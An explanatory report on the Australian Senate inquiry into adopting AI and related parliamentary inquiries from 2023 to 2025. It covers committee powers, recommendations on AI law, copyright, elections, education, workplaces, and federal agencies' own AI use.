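# The Australian Senate inquiry into adopting AI and the parliamentary AI inquiries that ran beside it

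## The committees, their powers and the order of events

Between May 2023 and March 2025, committees of Australia's federal Parliament ran several overlapping inquiries into artificial intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (the Senate committee) ran the broadest, which covered the whole economy. The House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training (the education committee) examined AI in schools and universities, and then in workplaces. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (the audit committee) examined government bodies' own use of AI. Anthony Albanese's Labor government held office throughout and was drafting its own proposals for AI law while the committees sat. The government responded to the Senate committee in March 2026, and Parliament set up a new joint committee on AI in August 2026.

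### What the committees are

Australia's Parliament has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. The party or coalition with a majority in the House forms the government, which often has no majority in the Senate. Either chamber can refer a subject to a committee, a small group of its members, and the two can also refer a subject to a joint committee with members from both.

A standing committee lasts for the life of a parliament and keeps to one field, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 4*, a guide to House committees. The education committee is a standing committee. A select committee has a single task and, under the rules in the Parliament of Australia's *Senate Committees*, ceases to exist once it presents its final report. The Senate committee was a select committee, so it no longer existed to press the government for a response when one was due.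 Joint committees draw members from both chambers. The audit committee is both joint and statutory, which means an Act of Parliament created it and sets out its powers.

The government generally has a majority on House committees and usually holds the chair. The Senate sets the size of a select committee in the resolution that creates it, typically at five to nine members, and the chair can come from any party. Tony Sheldon of Labor chaired the Senate committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was his deputy (Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024, opening pages). The other members at the end were Lisa Darmanin of Labor, the independent David Pocock, and James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the Coalition, the conservative opposition. (The Australian Cinematographers Society's *Senate report on adopting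 AI* (2024) wrongly lists Reynolds as Labor.) Labor therefore held two of the six seats, so Sheldon could not get a report adopted with Labor votes alone.

Committees can summon witnesses and demand documents. A person who refuses to appear, or who lies, risks a reprimand, a fine or prison for contempt. Senate committees rarely use compulsion, because most witnesses want to put their case. A committee usually publishes its terms of reference, invites written submissions from anyone, questions some of the people who made them in public, and then writes a report. Members can attach a dissenting report if they disagree with the majority, or "additional comments" if they want to add to the majority view without necessarily opposing it.

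A committee can compel evidence, but it can only recommend a new law, a new regulator or a change in how departments work, because such action is up to the executive (ministers and the public service under them). The Senate cannot make those changes on its own either. When one of its committees recommends them, a senator usually moves that the Senate "note" the report, which allows a debate but decides nothing.

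### When the government has to answer

A government response is the formal written reply to a committee's report. The government may accept a recommendation in whole or in part, reject it, or promise to consider it further. The deadline for responding depends on the chamber.

The government has three months to respond to a committee report tabled (formally presented) in the Senate. This practice dates from a Senate resolution of 14 March 1973, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports*, and successive governments have committed to it. Since 1994 the Senate has also expected responses to address any dissenting report or added comments. On 29 September 2010 the House adopted a six-month limit for reports from its own committees and joint committees. That resolution left the three-month limit in force for reports tabled in the Senate, according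 to a Parliament of Australia list of overdue responses. Both limits therefore apply to a joint committee report tabled in both chambers.

On that basis, the government was due to reply to the Senate committee's final report by late February 2025. The Australian Government (2026) replied in March 2026, about a year late. The six-month deadline for replying to the education committee's report on schools and universities was in March 2025.

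Late replies of this kind are common. The Senate's remedy is to publicise them, and its President tables a list of outstanding replies twice a year. In *Question to the Prime Minister*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) said in February 2026 that committees had produced 78 reports since Labor took office in 2022, of which four had received a reply within six months and 57 had received none. In a separate tally reported by Shepparton News, crossbenchers, the members who belong to neither the government nor the opposition, found more than 100 replies overdue, half of them by over a year. These counts come from critics, but they suggest that a late answer to an AI report need not mean any special reluctance about AI.

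### The inquiries in order

| Inquiry | Began | Reported | Scope | Chair | Submissions | Public hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education committee, *Study Buddy or Influencer* | 24 May 2023 | Dated August 2024, tabled 10 September 2024 | Generative AI in early childhood, school and higher education | Lisa Chesters | Over 100 | 15 |
| Senate committee | 26 March 2024 | 26 November 2024 | Opportunities and impacts of AI across the economy, including democracy and the environment | Tony Sheldon | 245 | 6 |
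| Education committee, *The Future of Work* | 9 April 2024 | 11 February 2025 | AI and automated decisions in workplaces | Lisa Chesters | 66 | 11 |
| Audit committee, Report 510, *Proceed with Caution* | 12 September 2024 | Dated February 2025, released 4 March 2025 | Use and governance of AI by federal public bodies | Linda Burney | 46 | 2 |

Two of these reports have two dates each, which is why accounts of them differ. The Parliament of Australia's *Study Buddy or Influencer* (2024) has August on its title page, but the committee tabled it on 10 September. Bowman's *Study buddy or influencer* (2024) covered its 25 recommendations the same day. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit announced its report on 4 March 2025 in *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025).

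Three other parliamentary committees also examined AI. A select committee of the South Australian Parliament reported on AI in November 2023. A committee of the New South Wales Parliament began an inquiry in June 2023 and reported in July 2024. The federal Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security made AI one focus of its yearly review of six intelligence agencies, published in February 2025.

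The federal inquiries started in different ways. Jason Clare, the education minister, referred the education committee's first inquiry, and Tony Burke, then the workplace minister, referred its second. The Senate created its committee by resolution. According to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Terms of Reference*, that committee learned while examining the government's 2022–23 accounts that agencies were taking up AI, possibly without adequate rules for governing it, and opened a separate inquiry to find out more.

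The committees also gathered evidence differently. The education committee appointed four outside experts, who met with it before the first hearing and after the last, and its members visited a university and two schools to watch AI tools in use. The audit committee held only two hearings, but it also sent written questions to agencies already using AI, 40 of which replied.

The government opened consultation on its guardrails paper on 5 September 2024. The education committee tabled its report on the 10th, the Senate committee held its last hearing on the 11th, and the audit committee adopted its inquiry on the 12th. On the 17th the Senate extended its committee's deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that members could see whether generative AI affected the United States election on 5 November. The members later concluded that it had made no significant difference to the result.

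The Senate committee also issued an interim report on AI and elections in 2024. The first chapter of the final report wrongly dates it to 10 October 2023, more than five months before the committee existed. A law blog post of 12 October 2024, barnoldlaw's *Fakes* (2024), quoted the interim recommendations. The exact day is slightly uncertain because SBS's *Why you could see deepfake ads in the run-up* reports that the interim report came out on a Friday, and 10 October 2024 was a Thursday.

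### What the committees knew of one another

In the introduction to its report, the education committee described two other inquiries as under way. One was the Senate inquiry, which it expected to report in September 2024. The other was the New South Wales inquiry, which had taken evidence on education from the Australian Education Union and the University of Sydney. The New South Wales committee had already reported in July.

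The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit reported last and gave the fullest list of the other inquiries. It named and dated the education committee's two reports, the Senate committee's report, the intelligence review and both state inquiries. The committee said these had looked at AI in Australia more widely or in other fields, while its own inquiry dealt with AI inside the public sector, above all in the Australian Public Service, the core federal workforce. It also cited a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, for the view that debate had focused on governments as regulators of AI and neglected them as users of it.

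The Senate committee's opening chapter mentions no other parliamentary inquiry, and neither does the education committee's introduction to *The Future of Work*. But when the *Future of Work* inquiry was launched, Chesters presented it in a press release as the next step after the education inquiry (House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training, 2024).

These introductions, terms of reference and press releases record no formal coordination, such as joint hearings, pooling of evidence between committees or an agreed division of subjects. The audit committee did reuse submissions, but from its own inquiry into the government's accounts. Under a Senate rule, printed in the Parliament of Australia's *Standing and Select Committees*, the Senate's standing committees must "take care not to inquire into" matters before one of its select committees, but the rule does not apply to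 House or joint committees. The inquiries did share witnesses. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for federal departments, told both the Senate committee and the audit committee that government had until recently used AI only for narrow, specific tasks.

The committees also used different definitions of AI. The Senate committee based its definitions largely on a government discussion paper of June 2023, and the education committee quoted one from Amazon Web Services. The audit committee gave the OECD's definition and remarked that the federal government had no common glossary. The committees differed less on generative AI, which means models that produce new text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. All three gave ChatGPT as an example.

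### Automated decisions and the Robodebt scheme

Automated decision-making is an older and broader idea than AI. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence defined it as the use of automated systems in any part of reaching a decision, whether they make the final decision, recommend one to an official, or guide the official through the facts and the law. These systems need not contain any AI, but the committee treated them as within its remit because policies for AI might also reduce their risks.

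Under a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's federal welfare agency used an automated process to spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights, compared the averages with the income they had declared, and demanded repayment of debts that in many cases did not exist. The method was unlawful and affected more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023. Because the harm came from simple arithmetic applied on a large scale with too little human checking, Australian debate about AI in government tends to begin with automated decisions of every kind, including those made by software that would not be considered AI.

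In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department was preparing a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, in response to a recommendation from the royal commission.

### The guardrails paper of September 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the government's main proposal for AI law in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024). The Senate committee had held five of its six hearings before the department's paper came out, and the education committee had already written its report. Only the audit committee did all its work afterwards.

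The department found that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". Existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, apply to AI, but they mostly take effect after harm has occurred and tend to bind the business using a model more than the company that built it. The department therefore proposed ten mandatory guardrails for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. Organisations would have to assign responsibility for compliance, manage risks, control the quality of their data, test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and keep a human able to step in. They would also have to tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, give them a way to contest it, share information along the supply chain, keep records, and certify compliance before a system went on the market.

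Much then depends on what counts as high-risk, and the department proposed two categories. The first covers known or foreseeable uses, which an organisation would assess against a set of principles. It would weigh the possible harm to a person's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, environment or rule of law, along with how severe and widespread that harm could be. The department also asked whether Australia should instead list specific high-risk uses, as the European Union and Canada had preferred to do. The second category covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. The department was less settled on how to define this category, and asked whether to set the threshold by computing power, by expert advice or in some other way.

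It set out three ways to turn the guardrails into law.

Option 1 would write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But duties that apply before a product reaches the market would be possible only where a sector's law already allows them, as the law on medicines and medical devices does. The department expected "regulatory siloes" and thought this option might need parts of the other two to work fully.

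Option 2 would put one set of definitions and guardrails into a framework law. Its provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their current powers. Definitions would be consistent across the economy, but gaps in the regulators' powers, especially over developers, would remain.

Option 3 was a single AI Act for the whole economy, enforceable in its own right and overseen by an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department saw this as the most consistent of the three options and the one that would apply directly to developers. The drawbacks were possible duplication and the time and money needed to equip a regulator. To limit overlap, the department suggested letting a sector's own law prevail wherever it already met the standard. This idea came from a Canadian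 bill, which lapsed in January 2025 when Canada's Parliament was prorogued. The department did not choose between the options, though it criticised Option 1 most.

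## What submissions and hearings led the Senate and education committees to recommend

Both committees relied mainly on written submissions and answers at hearings. This evidence is useful for learning what organisations want, what people have experienced and which harms they report. However, people with a grievance or an interest are the most likely to write in, so submissions are a poor guide to how common a harm is. Submissions and hearings also cannot show whether a proposed remedy would work.

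Some submissions included surveys, but several of these measured fears about AI rather than lost income. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, a chapter of the Senate committee's final report, 94 per cent of the Australian Writers' Guild members who answered a survey expected AI to damage their livelihoods. In another survey, 82 per cent of music creators thought it might stop them making a living from their work. Creative Australia, the federal arts agency, surveyed artists more widely and got more mixed answers, with 43 per cent of composers and 29 per cent of writers expecting AI to increase their own chances to earn.

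The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, told senators that AI's effect on productivity was hard to estimate reliably, but cited one estimate of up to $115 billion by 2030. Steven Worrall of Microsoft told a hearing that AI could contribute up to $115 billion a year and create 200,000 jobs. The Coalition senators later used Worrall's figures to argue against stricter rules for AI at work, without mentioning the Commission's warning.

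Hearings were most useful when witnesses had information that was not available elsewhere. Senators asked three companies whether they trained AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment. Google's representative conceded that Google did, and argued that models would otherwise know little about modern events. Amazon would not disclose its sources. Meta replied that it had used too much data to know whether particular items were under copyright. This evidence led fairly directly to recommendation 9, which called for developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use and pay for them. The evidence did not show how many Australian works the companies had used or what a fair payment would be.

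The education committee recommended research on generative AI because its witnesses could not supply the facts it needed. The committee found "no compelling evidence" that generative AI tools would give any advantage to learning, according to *Impacts on teachers and education system*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia's *Study Buddy or Influencer*. It recommended a fund for universities to study the technology's good and bad effects, and a national research centre on its use in schools and universities.

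### The Senate committee's 13 recommendations

The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) lists 13 recommendations. The four senators from outside the Coalition backed them, though two wanted more. The Coalition members, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented but opposed only one recommendation outright.

| No. | What the committee asked for | Coalition senators' position |
|---|---|---|
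| 1 | A dedicated AI law for the whole economy, on the model of Option 3 | Only as a last resort |
| 2 | A definition of high-risk uses based on principles, with an open-ended list of examples | List unnecessary if the principles are robust |
| 3 | General-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list | Same objection |
| 4 | More support for domestic AI capability | Agreed that it was important |
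| 5 | AI that affects people's rights at work to count as high-risk | Opposed |
| 6 | Work health and safety law to cover the workplace risks of AI | Supported for genuine health and safety risks |
| 7 | Consultation with workers and employers on further rules | Supported |
| 8 | Continued consultation with creative workers on the use of their work | Condemned copyright breaches, no position on consultation |
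| 9 | Developers to disclose, license and pay for copyrighted training material | Urged openness, no position on a legal duty |
| 10 | Urgent consultation on paying creators when AI output based on their work is sold | Supported |
| 11 | The privacy review's proposals on automated decisions | Reserved |
| 12 | A legal framework and monitoring body for automated decisions in government services | Reserved |
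| 13 | A coordinated approach to the growth of AI infrastructure | Supported |

The main dispute over recommendation 1 was whether existing laws would be enough. The Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the technology lobby group DIGI wanted the government to look to existing law first. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, wanted it to adapt those laws and then regulate any gaps. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence attributed such arguments "particularly" to big technology companies, which understates how widely witnesses shared them.

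The majority drew heavily on the guardrails paper. Many laws assume that a human makes each decision, so it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system makes one. People also struggle to use existing remedies if they cannot find out how a system works. The majority rejected Option 1, which would write the guardrails into existing laws, because it expected inconsistent rules for different sectors. It saw merit in both Option 2, a framework law that other Acts would bring into force, and Option 3, a single AI Act. It chose Option 3 because amending Acts one at a time could leave some rights unprotected, and Parliament would have to keep updating many Acts as the technology changed. That argument is weaker against Option 2, which would also have set common definitions. The majority accepted that a single Act might duplicate existing rules, and asked the government to keep this to a minimum.

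The majority wanted to define high-risk AI by principles, because a closed list could miss new uses, and to add examples, because principles alone could leave businesses unsure. The Law Council and the Tech Council, which represents technology companies, had both supported this combination.

Recommendation 3 has a weaker basis. The guardrails paper had treated the most capable general-purpose models as a separate category and asked where to set the threshold. The committee instead put all general-purpose models on a list of high-risk *uses*, with no threshold. Some of its reasons concerned the models, such as their opacity and wide range of applications. Others concerned the companies' market power, record on regulation and "disappointing avoidance" of the committee's questions. The majority responded to the objection that compliance would be burdensome by saying that firms able to build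 such models could afford it. That may be true of Google or Meta, but a smaller developer could also build a general-purpose model.

Recommendation 4 is that the government "continue to increase" its support for what witnesses called sovereign capability, with a focus on Australia's existing strengths and First Nations perspectives. CSIRO, the national science agency, defined sovereign capability as a country's ability to use a technology effectively without inputs from abroad. For AI, this would include computing power, secure data storage, skilled workers and data for training models. The Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* reports that 544 Australian companies had AI as their main business in 2023, and that about 85 per cent of Australian AI companies had 50 or fewer employees. Some witnesses discussed building an Australian foundation model, a large model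 that others can adapt to many uses, but the recommendation does not include one or specify an amount of funding.

The recommendations on work rest mostly on evidence from unions. The Victorian Trades Hall Council described employers tracking keystrokes, emails and behaviour, and the shop workers' union said that rostering apps made it harder for staff to plan around caring duties. Recommendation 5 followed from the committee's view that employers have more bargaining power than workers and know more about how AI shapes the work. The committee also objected to an example in the guardrails paper that treated software that fills in payroll data as unlikely to be high-risk. It pointed out that a payroll error can seriously harm the person who goes unpaid.

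Recommendation 6 had wider support. Work health and safety law already requires employers to identify and reduce risks and to consult their staff, and it lets workers stop work in serious and imminent danger. Unions, lawyers, a think tank and two Australian AI suppliers saw this law as a model for regulating AI. The Australian Council of Trade Unions cited data linking fewer physical hazards to workplaces that had adopted AI and also gave workers a formal voice, but workplaces that consult their staff may be safer for other reasons. The committee said it had run out of time to examine job losses, management by algorithm and workplace surveillance in detail, and referred to the education committee's inquiry into workplaces, which was then under way.

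The committee's language on copyright went further than its legal findings. Recommendation 8 refers to the "unprecedented theft" of creative work, but elsewhere the committee said only that training on such work without permission was likely to breach Australian law, and that if it was not already unlawful it should be. The Australian Copyright Council had said such training "may" infringe copyright. A copyright group for schools and vocational colleges argued that Australian law was much stricter than American law and held back AI development. The Copyright Agency, which licenses works for their owners, replied that developers could already license plenty of material, and that more than 24 copyright cases against AI developers were under way in the United States. The committee sided with the creators on disclosure and payment for training. It was less sure how to pay them for what a model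 produces, so in recommendation 10 it asked only for more consultation.

The committee adopted existing proposals on automated decisions. Recommendation 11 would let people ask for meaningful information about how a largely automated decision with a serious effect on them was reached. Recommendation 12 would carry out two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful welfare debt scheme. The committee's last chapter covers the energy, water and land that data centres use, but in Recommendation 13 the committee called only for "a coordinated, holistic approach" and set no target for any of them.

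### What the other senators wanted

McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, argued that Parliament should pass an AI Act only to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They expected such an Act to hold back productivity, which was barely growing. The majority's case against Option 1 answers part of this, but neither the majority nor the dissenters estimated what an Act would cost businesses.

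They opposed recommendation 5, arguing that not all uses of AI by "people at work" are high-risk. The recommendation is narrower than that and covers AI that affects people's *rights* at work. But the committee's payroll example suggests it read those rights broadly, so the worry about red tape had some basis. On recommendation 6, they rejected the union view that monitoring keystrokes and emails was "dehumanising" and wanted safety law to apply only where AI posed a real threat to health or safety.

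The two senators also accused the government of "complete inaction" on AI policy. This was an exaggeration, because the government had published a voluntary safety standard and the guardrails paper in September 2024. The senators offered no alternative recommendations, as the government later noted.

The other two non-Labor senators argued in the opposite direction. The Australian Greens thought the focus on high-risk AI neglected everyday uses, and asked for consultation on a national AI strategy. They also objected that companies were reinterpreting old contracts, some signed before generative AI existed, as permission to train models on a performer's voice or a writer's work. The 13 recommendations do not address this practice, and the Greens wanted regulatory guidance to stop it. They would have allowed automated decisions without human involvement only if they left the affected person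 better off, and proposed energy and water benchmarks for data centres.

Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported every recommendation but wanted some to "go further, faster". He asked the government to introduce a guardrails law in the next sitting period, urgently bring in a bill to clarify how copyright applies to generative AI, and fund a national AI safety centre. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, had told the committee that the existing National AI Centre existed to promote adoption, and that a separate body should study the risks of the most advanced models. The majority recorded calls for such a body but made no recommendation on it.

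### Elections

The committee had dealt with elections separately in October 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) lists five recommendations:

1. Before the next federal election, introduce voluntary codes for watermarking AI-generated content and attaching a record of its origin.
2. Review possible rules on political deepfakes, including mandatory codes and bans during election periods, in time to legislate before the election of the 49th Parliament.
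3. Make any such laws fit with the guardrails and with planned laws on misinformation and truth in political advertising.
4. Apply the guardrails to AI used in elections and politics.
5. Improve AI literacy among the public, parliamentarians and government agencies.

The 2025 election chose the 48th Parliament, so the second recommendation gave the government until the following election, due by 2028. Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, had testified that the use of deepfakes was accelerating, and that electoral law required advertisements to be properly authorised but did not require their content to be true. Deepfake advertisements impersonating party leaders would therefore be allowed at the 2025 election if they were properly authorised, Dudley-Nicholson reported for the news agency AAP in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election*.

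Shoebridge (2024), in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, proposed banning unauthorised AI videos of candidates from when the election was formally called to the day after the vote. The ban would have exempted satire, fair criticism and news, and would have lapsed when the new Parliament began. The majority did not adopt it. InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes* contrasts this with South Korea, which had fast-tracked a law against deepfake campaign videos. Pocock later asked for a broader ban on any use of AI in electoral material.

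The Coalition's position hardened between the two reports. In October, McGrath and Reynolds's *Dissenting report* did not oppose the voluntary codes in principle, though it strongly opposed the third recommendation as a threat to free speech. In November the two senators opposed both. By then the committee had concluded that AI made no significant difference to the American election, and the government had introduced a bill requiring a notice on electoral material made or substantially altered with digital technology. The bill did not define AI, and the senators argued that even the committee's own definition would catch predictive text and minor photo edits, so campaigners would put the notice on everything. This is a strong objection to the bill but a much weaker one to voluntary codes. But the majority concluded that disinformation in the American election, much of which had not involved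 AI, showed that the threat to elections was real, and the committee endorsed its five recommendations again.

### Schools and universities

*Study Buddy or Influencer* does not number its recommendations. News outlets reported 25, although 26 of its paragraphs begin with "The Committee recommends". The report appears to include no dissent.

The committee recommended that the government consider making generative AI in education a national priority and build suitable tools into the curriculum, although it had found no compelling evidence yet that the technology benefits learning. It also asked federal, state and territory governments to fund every school to 100 per cent of the Schooling Resource Standard, the benchmark for school funding. Schools had argued over this funding long before ChatGPT, but the committee reasoned that full funding could help poorer communities get good AI tools.

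The committee also recommended including AI literacy in every school subject at the next curriculum review, and having locally made tools trained on material based on the Australian Curriculum, including Indigenous knowledge. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Integration practices and policies*, one of its expert advisers, James Curran, said that building a foundation model would cost more than $100 million. He thought the government was more likely to pay a company to retrain an existing model with better-filtered data. South Australia had already tried a customised chatbot, EdChat, in its schools. The state's education department reported that the content filters worked and that teachers and students enjoyed using it. But the department was judging its own project, and students can enjoy a tool without learning from it. The committee asked for an evaluation of such pilots before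 governments built more tools.

The committee was more cautious about young children. It advised against any use by children in early childhood services until a framework was in place, though staff could use AI for paperwork. Primary pupils could use specially designed tools with some features switched off, but not ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, already barred children under 13. One student told the committee that pupils who started early would assume they could always rely on AI. The committee also wanted the government to treat AI that detects students' emotions as an unacceptable risk in schools, as the European Union does. It wanted students' data to be used only for education, and companies to be barred from storing it offshore or selling it.

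The committee's firmest proposals concerned companies. It asked for a risk-based legal framework for education technology companies and AI developers, which would set mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems and apply beyond Australia's borders. Companies would have to submit products to independent quality checks, disclose their training data, explain how their algorithms affect users, and assess each product's effect on gender equality.

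The committee wanted new laws mainly for companies, along with compulsory bias audits for institutions that use AI and stronger privacy protection for students. For teaching, it mostly asked the government to "encourage", "promote" or "work with" others, which makes sense because the states, territories and non-government school authorities run the schools. National guidance had been in force since January 2024, but the committee's advisers disagreed about it. Leslie Loble called it a "fabulous first step" but worried about teachers' workload, while Julia Powles thought it was not yet a meaningful guide. The committee recommended more money to implement the guidance and wanted technical staff to take over the parts that ordinary teachers were not qualified to do.

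The committee recommended that universities teach AI skills in every degree and train future teachers to use the technology. Assessment was a harder problem, because generative AI can write a student's essay and software cannot reliably detect it. The University of Melbourne had tested a detector from the company Turnitin and found that it might wrongly flag people who wrote in simple, predictable sentences. The committee recommended standards rather than better detectors. It asked the national regulator for higher education to develop them with universities, including policies on who counts as the author of a piece of work.

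### Workplaces

*The Future of Work*, the education committee's report of February 2025, took up questions that the Senate committee had left to it. It recommended that the government classify AI systems used for employment-related purposes as high-risk, including hiring, pay, promotion, training and dismissal. The Senate committee's recommendation 5 covers much the same systems, but its test is whether the AI affects people's rights at work. The education committee's version would be easier to apply, because an employer usually knows what a system is for before anyone can show how it affects workers' rights. However, it could also cover harmless tools used for one of the listed purposes, which is close to what the Coalition senators had feared from recommendation 5. The education committee also wanted employers to remain liable under workplace law for decisions they make with AI, and wanted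 tighter limits on what they do with workers' data.

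## What auditors and agencies told the audit committee, and how the three reports compare

The audit committee began with the government's own accounts, while the Senate and education committees learned about AI mostly from people who chose to write to them. During the 2022–23 audits, 36 federal bodies told the Australian National Audit Office (2023) that they had adopted some form of emerging technology. That term includes AI but also robotic process automation, which is software that copies routine office work such as filling in forms. Twenty-seven of the 36 used AI, and 15 of those 27 had written no policies for it. The audit committee cites the 36 figure in the opening chapter of Report 510, the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction*, but 27 is the better count of bodies using AI.

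In February 2024 the committee made AI governance one theme of its inquiry into the Commonwealth financial statements, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee to scrutinise the Commonwealth Financial Statements* (2024). The audit office and the Digital Transformation Agency helped it contact bodies that were already using AI. The committee asked those bodies 14 questions, including where the technology came from, what they used it for and which rules governed it. By the time the committee opened a separate AI inquiry that September, the government had issued an AI policy for its agencies. The policy exempted Defence and the security agencies, and the committee wanted its own oversight, as Brookes reported in *Govt AI use to go under the microscope*.

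### What the agencies answered

Of the 40 bodies that replied, 24 were using generative AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia's Report 510. Three of the 24 used ChatGPT alongside or instead of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Seven of the 40 had blocked or restricted public generative AI tools on their networks. Eight had developed some or all of their AI themselves and kept the rights to the code.

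Some of this use was probably experimental, because the government ran a trial of Copilot from January to June 2024. In the trial's evaluation, 69 per cent of the staff surveyed said Copilot helped them finish tasks faster, and 61 per cent said it improved their work. The Digital Transformation Agency called the result a "perceived improvement".

The Australian Taxation Office told the committee that it used AI to review large amounts of unstructured data, build models that flag people who may not be complying with tax law, prompt taxpayers in real time, and draft and edit communications. Errors in the compliance models are more serious than a poor draft, which is easy to fix, because they could lead to investigations of the wrong people. By its own assessment, the office had long used AI "safely and responsibly". It also conceded that AI's results have generally become harder to explain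 as the technology has become more powerful, which makes human oversight more important.

The number of federal bodies using AI rose to 56 in 2023–24. Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place* described this as more than double the previous year's figure, citing the next annual report, the Australian National Audit Office's *Audits of the Financial Statements of Australian Government Entities* (2025). That is true only if the earlier figure is 27, the number using AI, and not 36.

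Just under 65 per cent of the 56 agencies had policies on using AI, compared with 44 per cent of the 27. But the number without such policies also grew, from 15 to at least 20, including Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which was then preparing the guardrails paper. Only 27 per cent of the 56 had policies for checking their AI systems. The figures for the 56 show the position in mid-2024, before the government required most agencies to name an official accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it.

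### How far to trust the figures

Agencies' answers are good evidence that AI is in use. They are also fairly good evidence of missing policies, because an agency has little reason to invent its own failings. They are much weaker evidence of how much an agency uses AI or how well it manages that use. A body where one team is trying out a chatbot counts the same as the tax office, and a written policy may have no effect on what staff do. The figure of 24 out of 40 also can't be taken to represent the whole government, because the committee had sought out bodies that already used AI.

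Agencies may also not know about all the AI they use. The National Archives told the committee that suppliers were adding AI to software already common across government. The Digital Transformation Agency warned that suppliers might not tell it when their products relied on another company's AI. Even with Copilot, it could see the contract under which Microsoft used OpenAI's model but not the controls on that model. Information Age reported that the audit office had begun a performance audit of AI at the tax office. Such an audit can examine what an agency does instead of relying on the agency's answers to a questionnaire.

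The Community and Public Sector Union surveyed federal public servants between August and October 2024. Twelve per cent of respondents said they used AI to help with their work, 16 per cent felt equipped to use it, and 92 per cent had received no training. The committee's chapter does not give the number of respondents or explain how the union found them, so we cannot generalise the results to the whole workforce. The results are consistent with the agencies' answers, since an agency can truthfully report using generative AI even if few of its staff do.

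The 92 per cent without training is less alarming than it looks, because most respondents did not use AI. But at least a third of those who did use it had no training, since 12 per cent of respondents used AI and only 8 per cent had any training. The survey is useful for warnings like this, and for identifying problems that managers might miss or prefer not to mention.

### The four recommendations of Report 510

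In its first recommendation in Report 510, the committee asked the Australian Public Service Commission to add questions on AI to its annual staff census as soon as possible, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. Staff would report which systems they used, for which tasks, with what training and with what effect on decisions. They would also report how they controlled the output and whether they understood the risks, including bias. The previous census drew more than 140,000 responses, according to iTnews' *Gov needs to run an AI use census*, which suggested that the new questions could uncover AI use that agencies had not recorded. Staff might not admit to using a banned tool, but the answers would come from far more people than the agencies' answers did, including people outside the union.

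The second recommendation was to convene a working group from across government within 12 months, though the committee set no date for it to finish. The group would *consider* standalone legislation on AI and other emerging technologies, mandatory rules for the public sector, compulsory training, a common glossary, who should enforce any new rules, and updates to the Archives Act. The National Archives wanted the Act to state plainly that records made with or by AI are government records, since officials may later need to show how they reached a decision.

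The same list includes a ban on using AI for "the surveillance of public sector staff". The ban is worded as absolute, but it is only for the group to consider. The committee did not define surveillance, and iTnews thought the term could cover anything from office software to security cameras. Some bodies had told the audit office that they used AI for monitoring and threat detection. A broad ban might stop an agency from using AI to spot an employee leaking tax records.

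The committee was firmer about Parliament's own role. It told the government to establish a permanent joint committee on AI by Act of Parliament. All legislation on the use of AI and other emerging technologies would go to this committee automatically, and it would look for gaps in the protection of human rights and democracy. It would report every year on AI across the federal government. Those are ordinary committee tasks. The Act would also require the new committee's approval for:

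- making or amending any "legislative rules" on the use of these technologies
- introducing or changing any federal rules or guidelines on their use in the public sector
- statutory appointments directly related to them.

These approvals would take a good deal of power from ministers. There is a precedent for approving appointments, because the audit committee already approves the choice of Auditor-General. "Legislative rules" probably means the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Either chamber can already strike down most such rules after a minister makes them, but the new committee could block them in advance, without a vote of either chamber. If the phrase also covers Acts, the committee could hold up a bill that both chambers wanted.

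The power over guidelines would affect daily administration most. The Digital Transformation Agency would need the committee's consent each time it revised its AI guidance, even to deal with a new product. This fits badly with chair Linda Burney's warning, in the Parliament of Australia's *Chair's foreword*, that AI could soon outpace the government's ability to govern it. The recommendation sets no time limit for approvals and makes no exception for Defence or the security agencies. It also does not specify who would hold a majority on the new committee. A government majority might approve whatever ministers sent it, while a majority from other parties could veto policies that ministers would still have to answer for.

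Riley's *Call for ‘continuous’ parliamentary oversight of AI in govt* shows that a committee with a Labor chair was asking a Labor government to accept these limits. Burney's foreword mentions no dissent, and the iTnews coverage mentions no objection to the approval powers.

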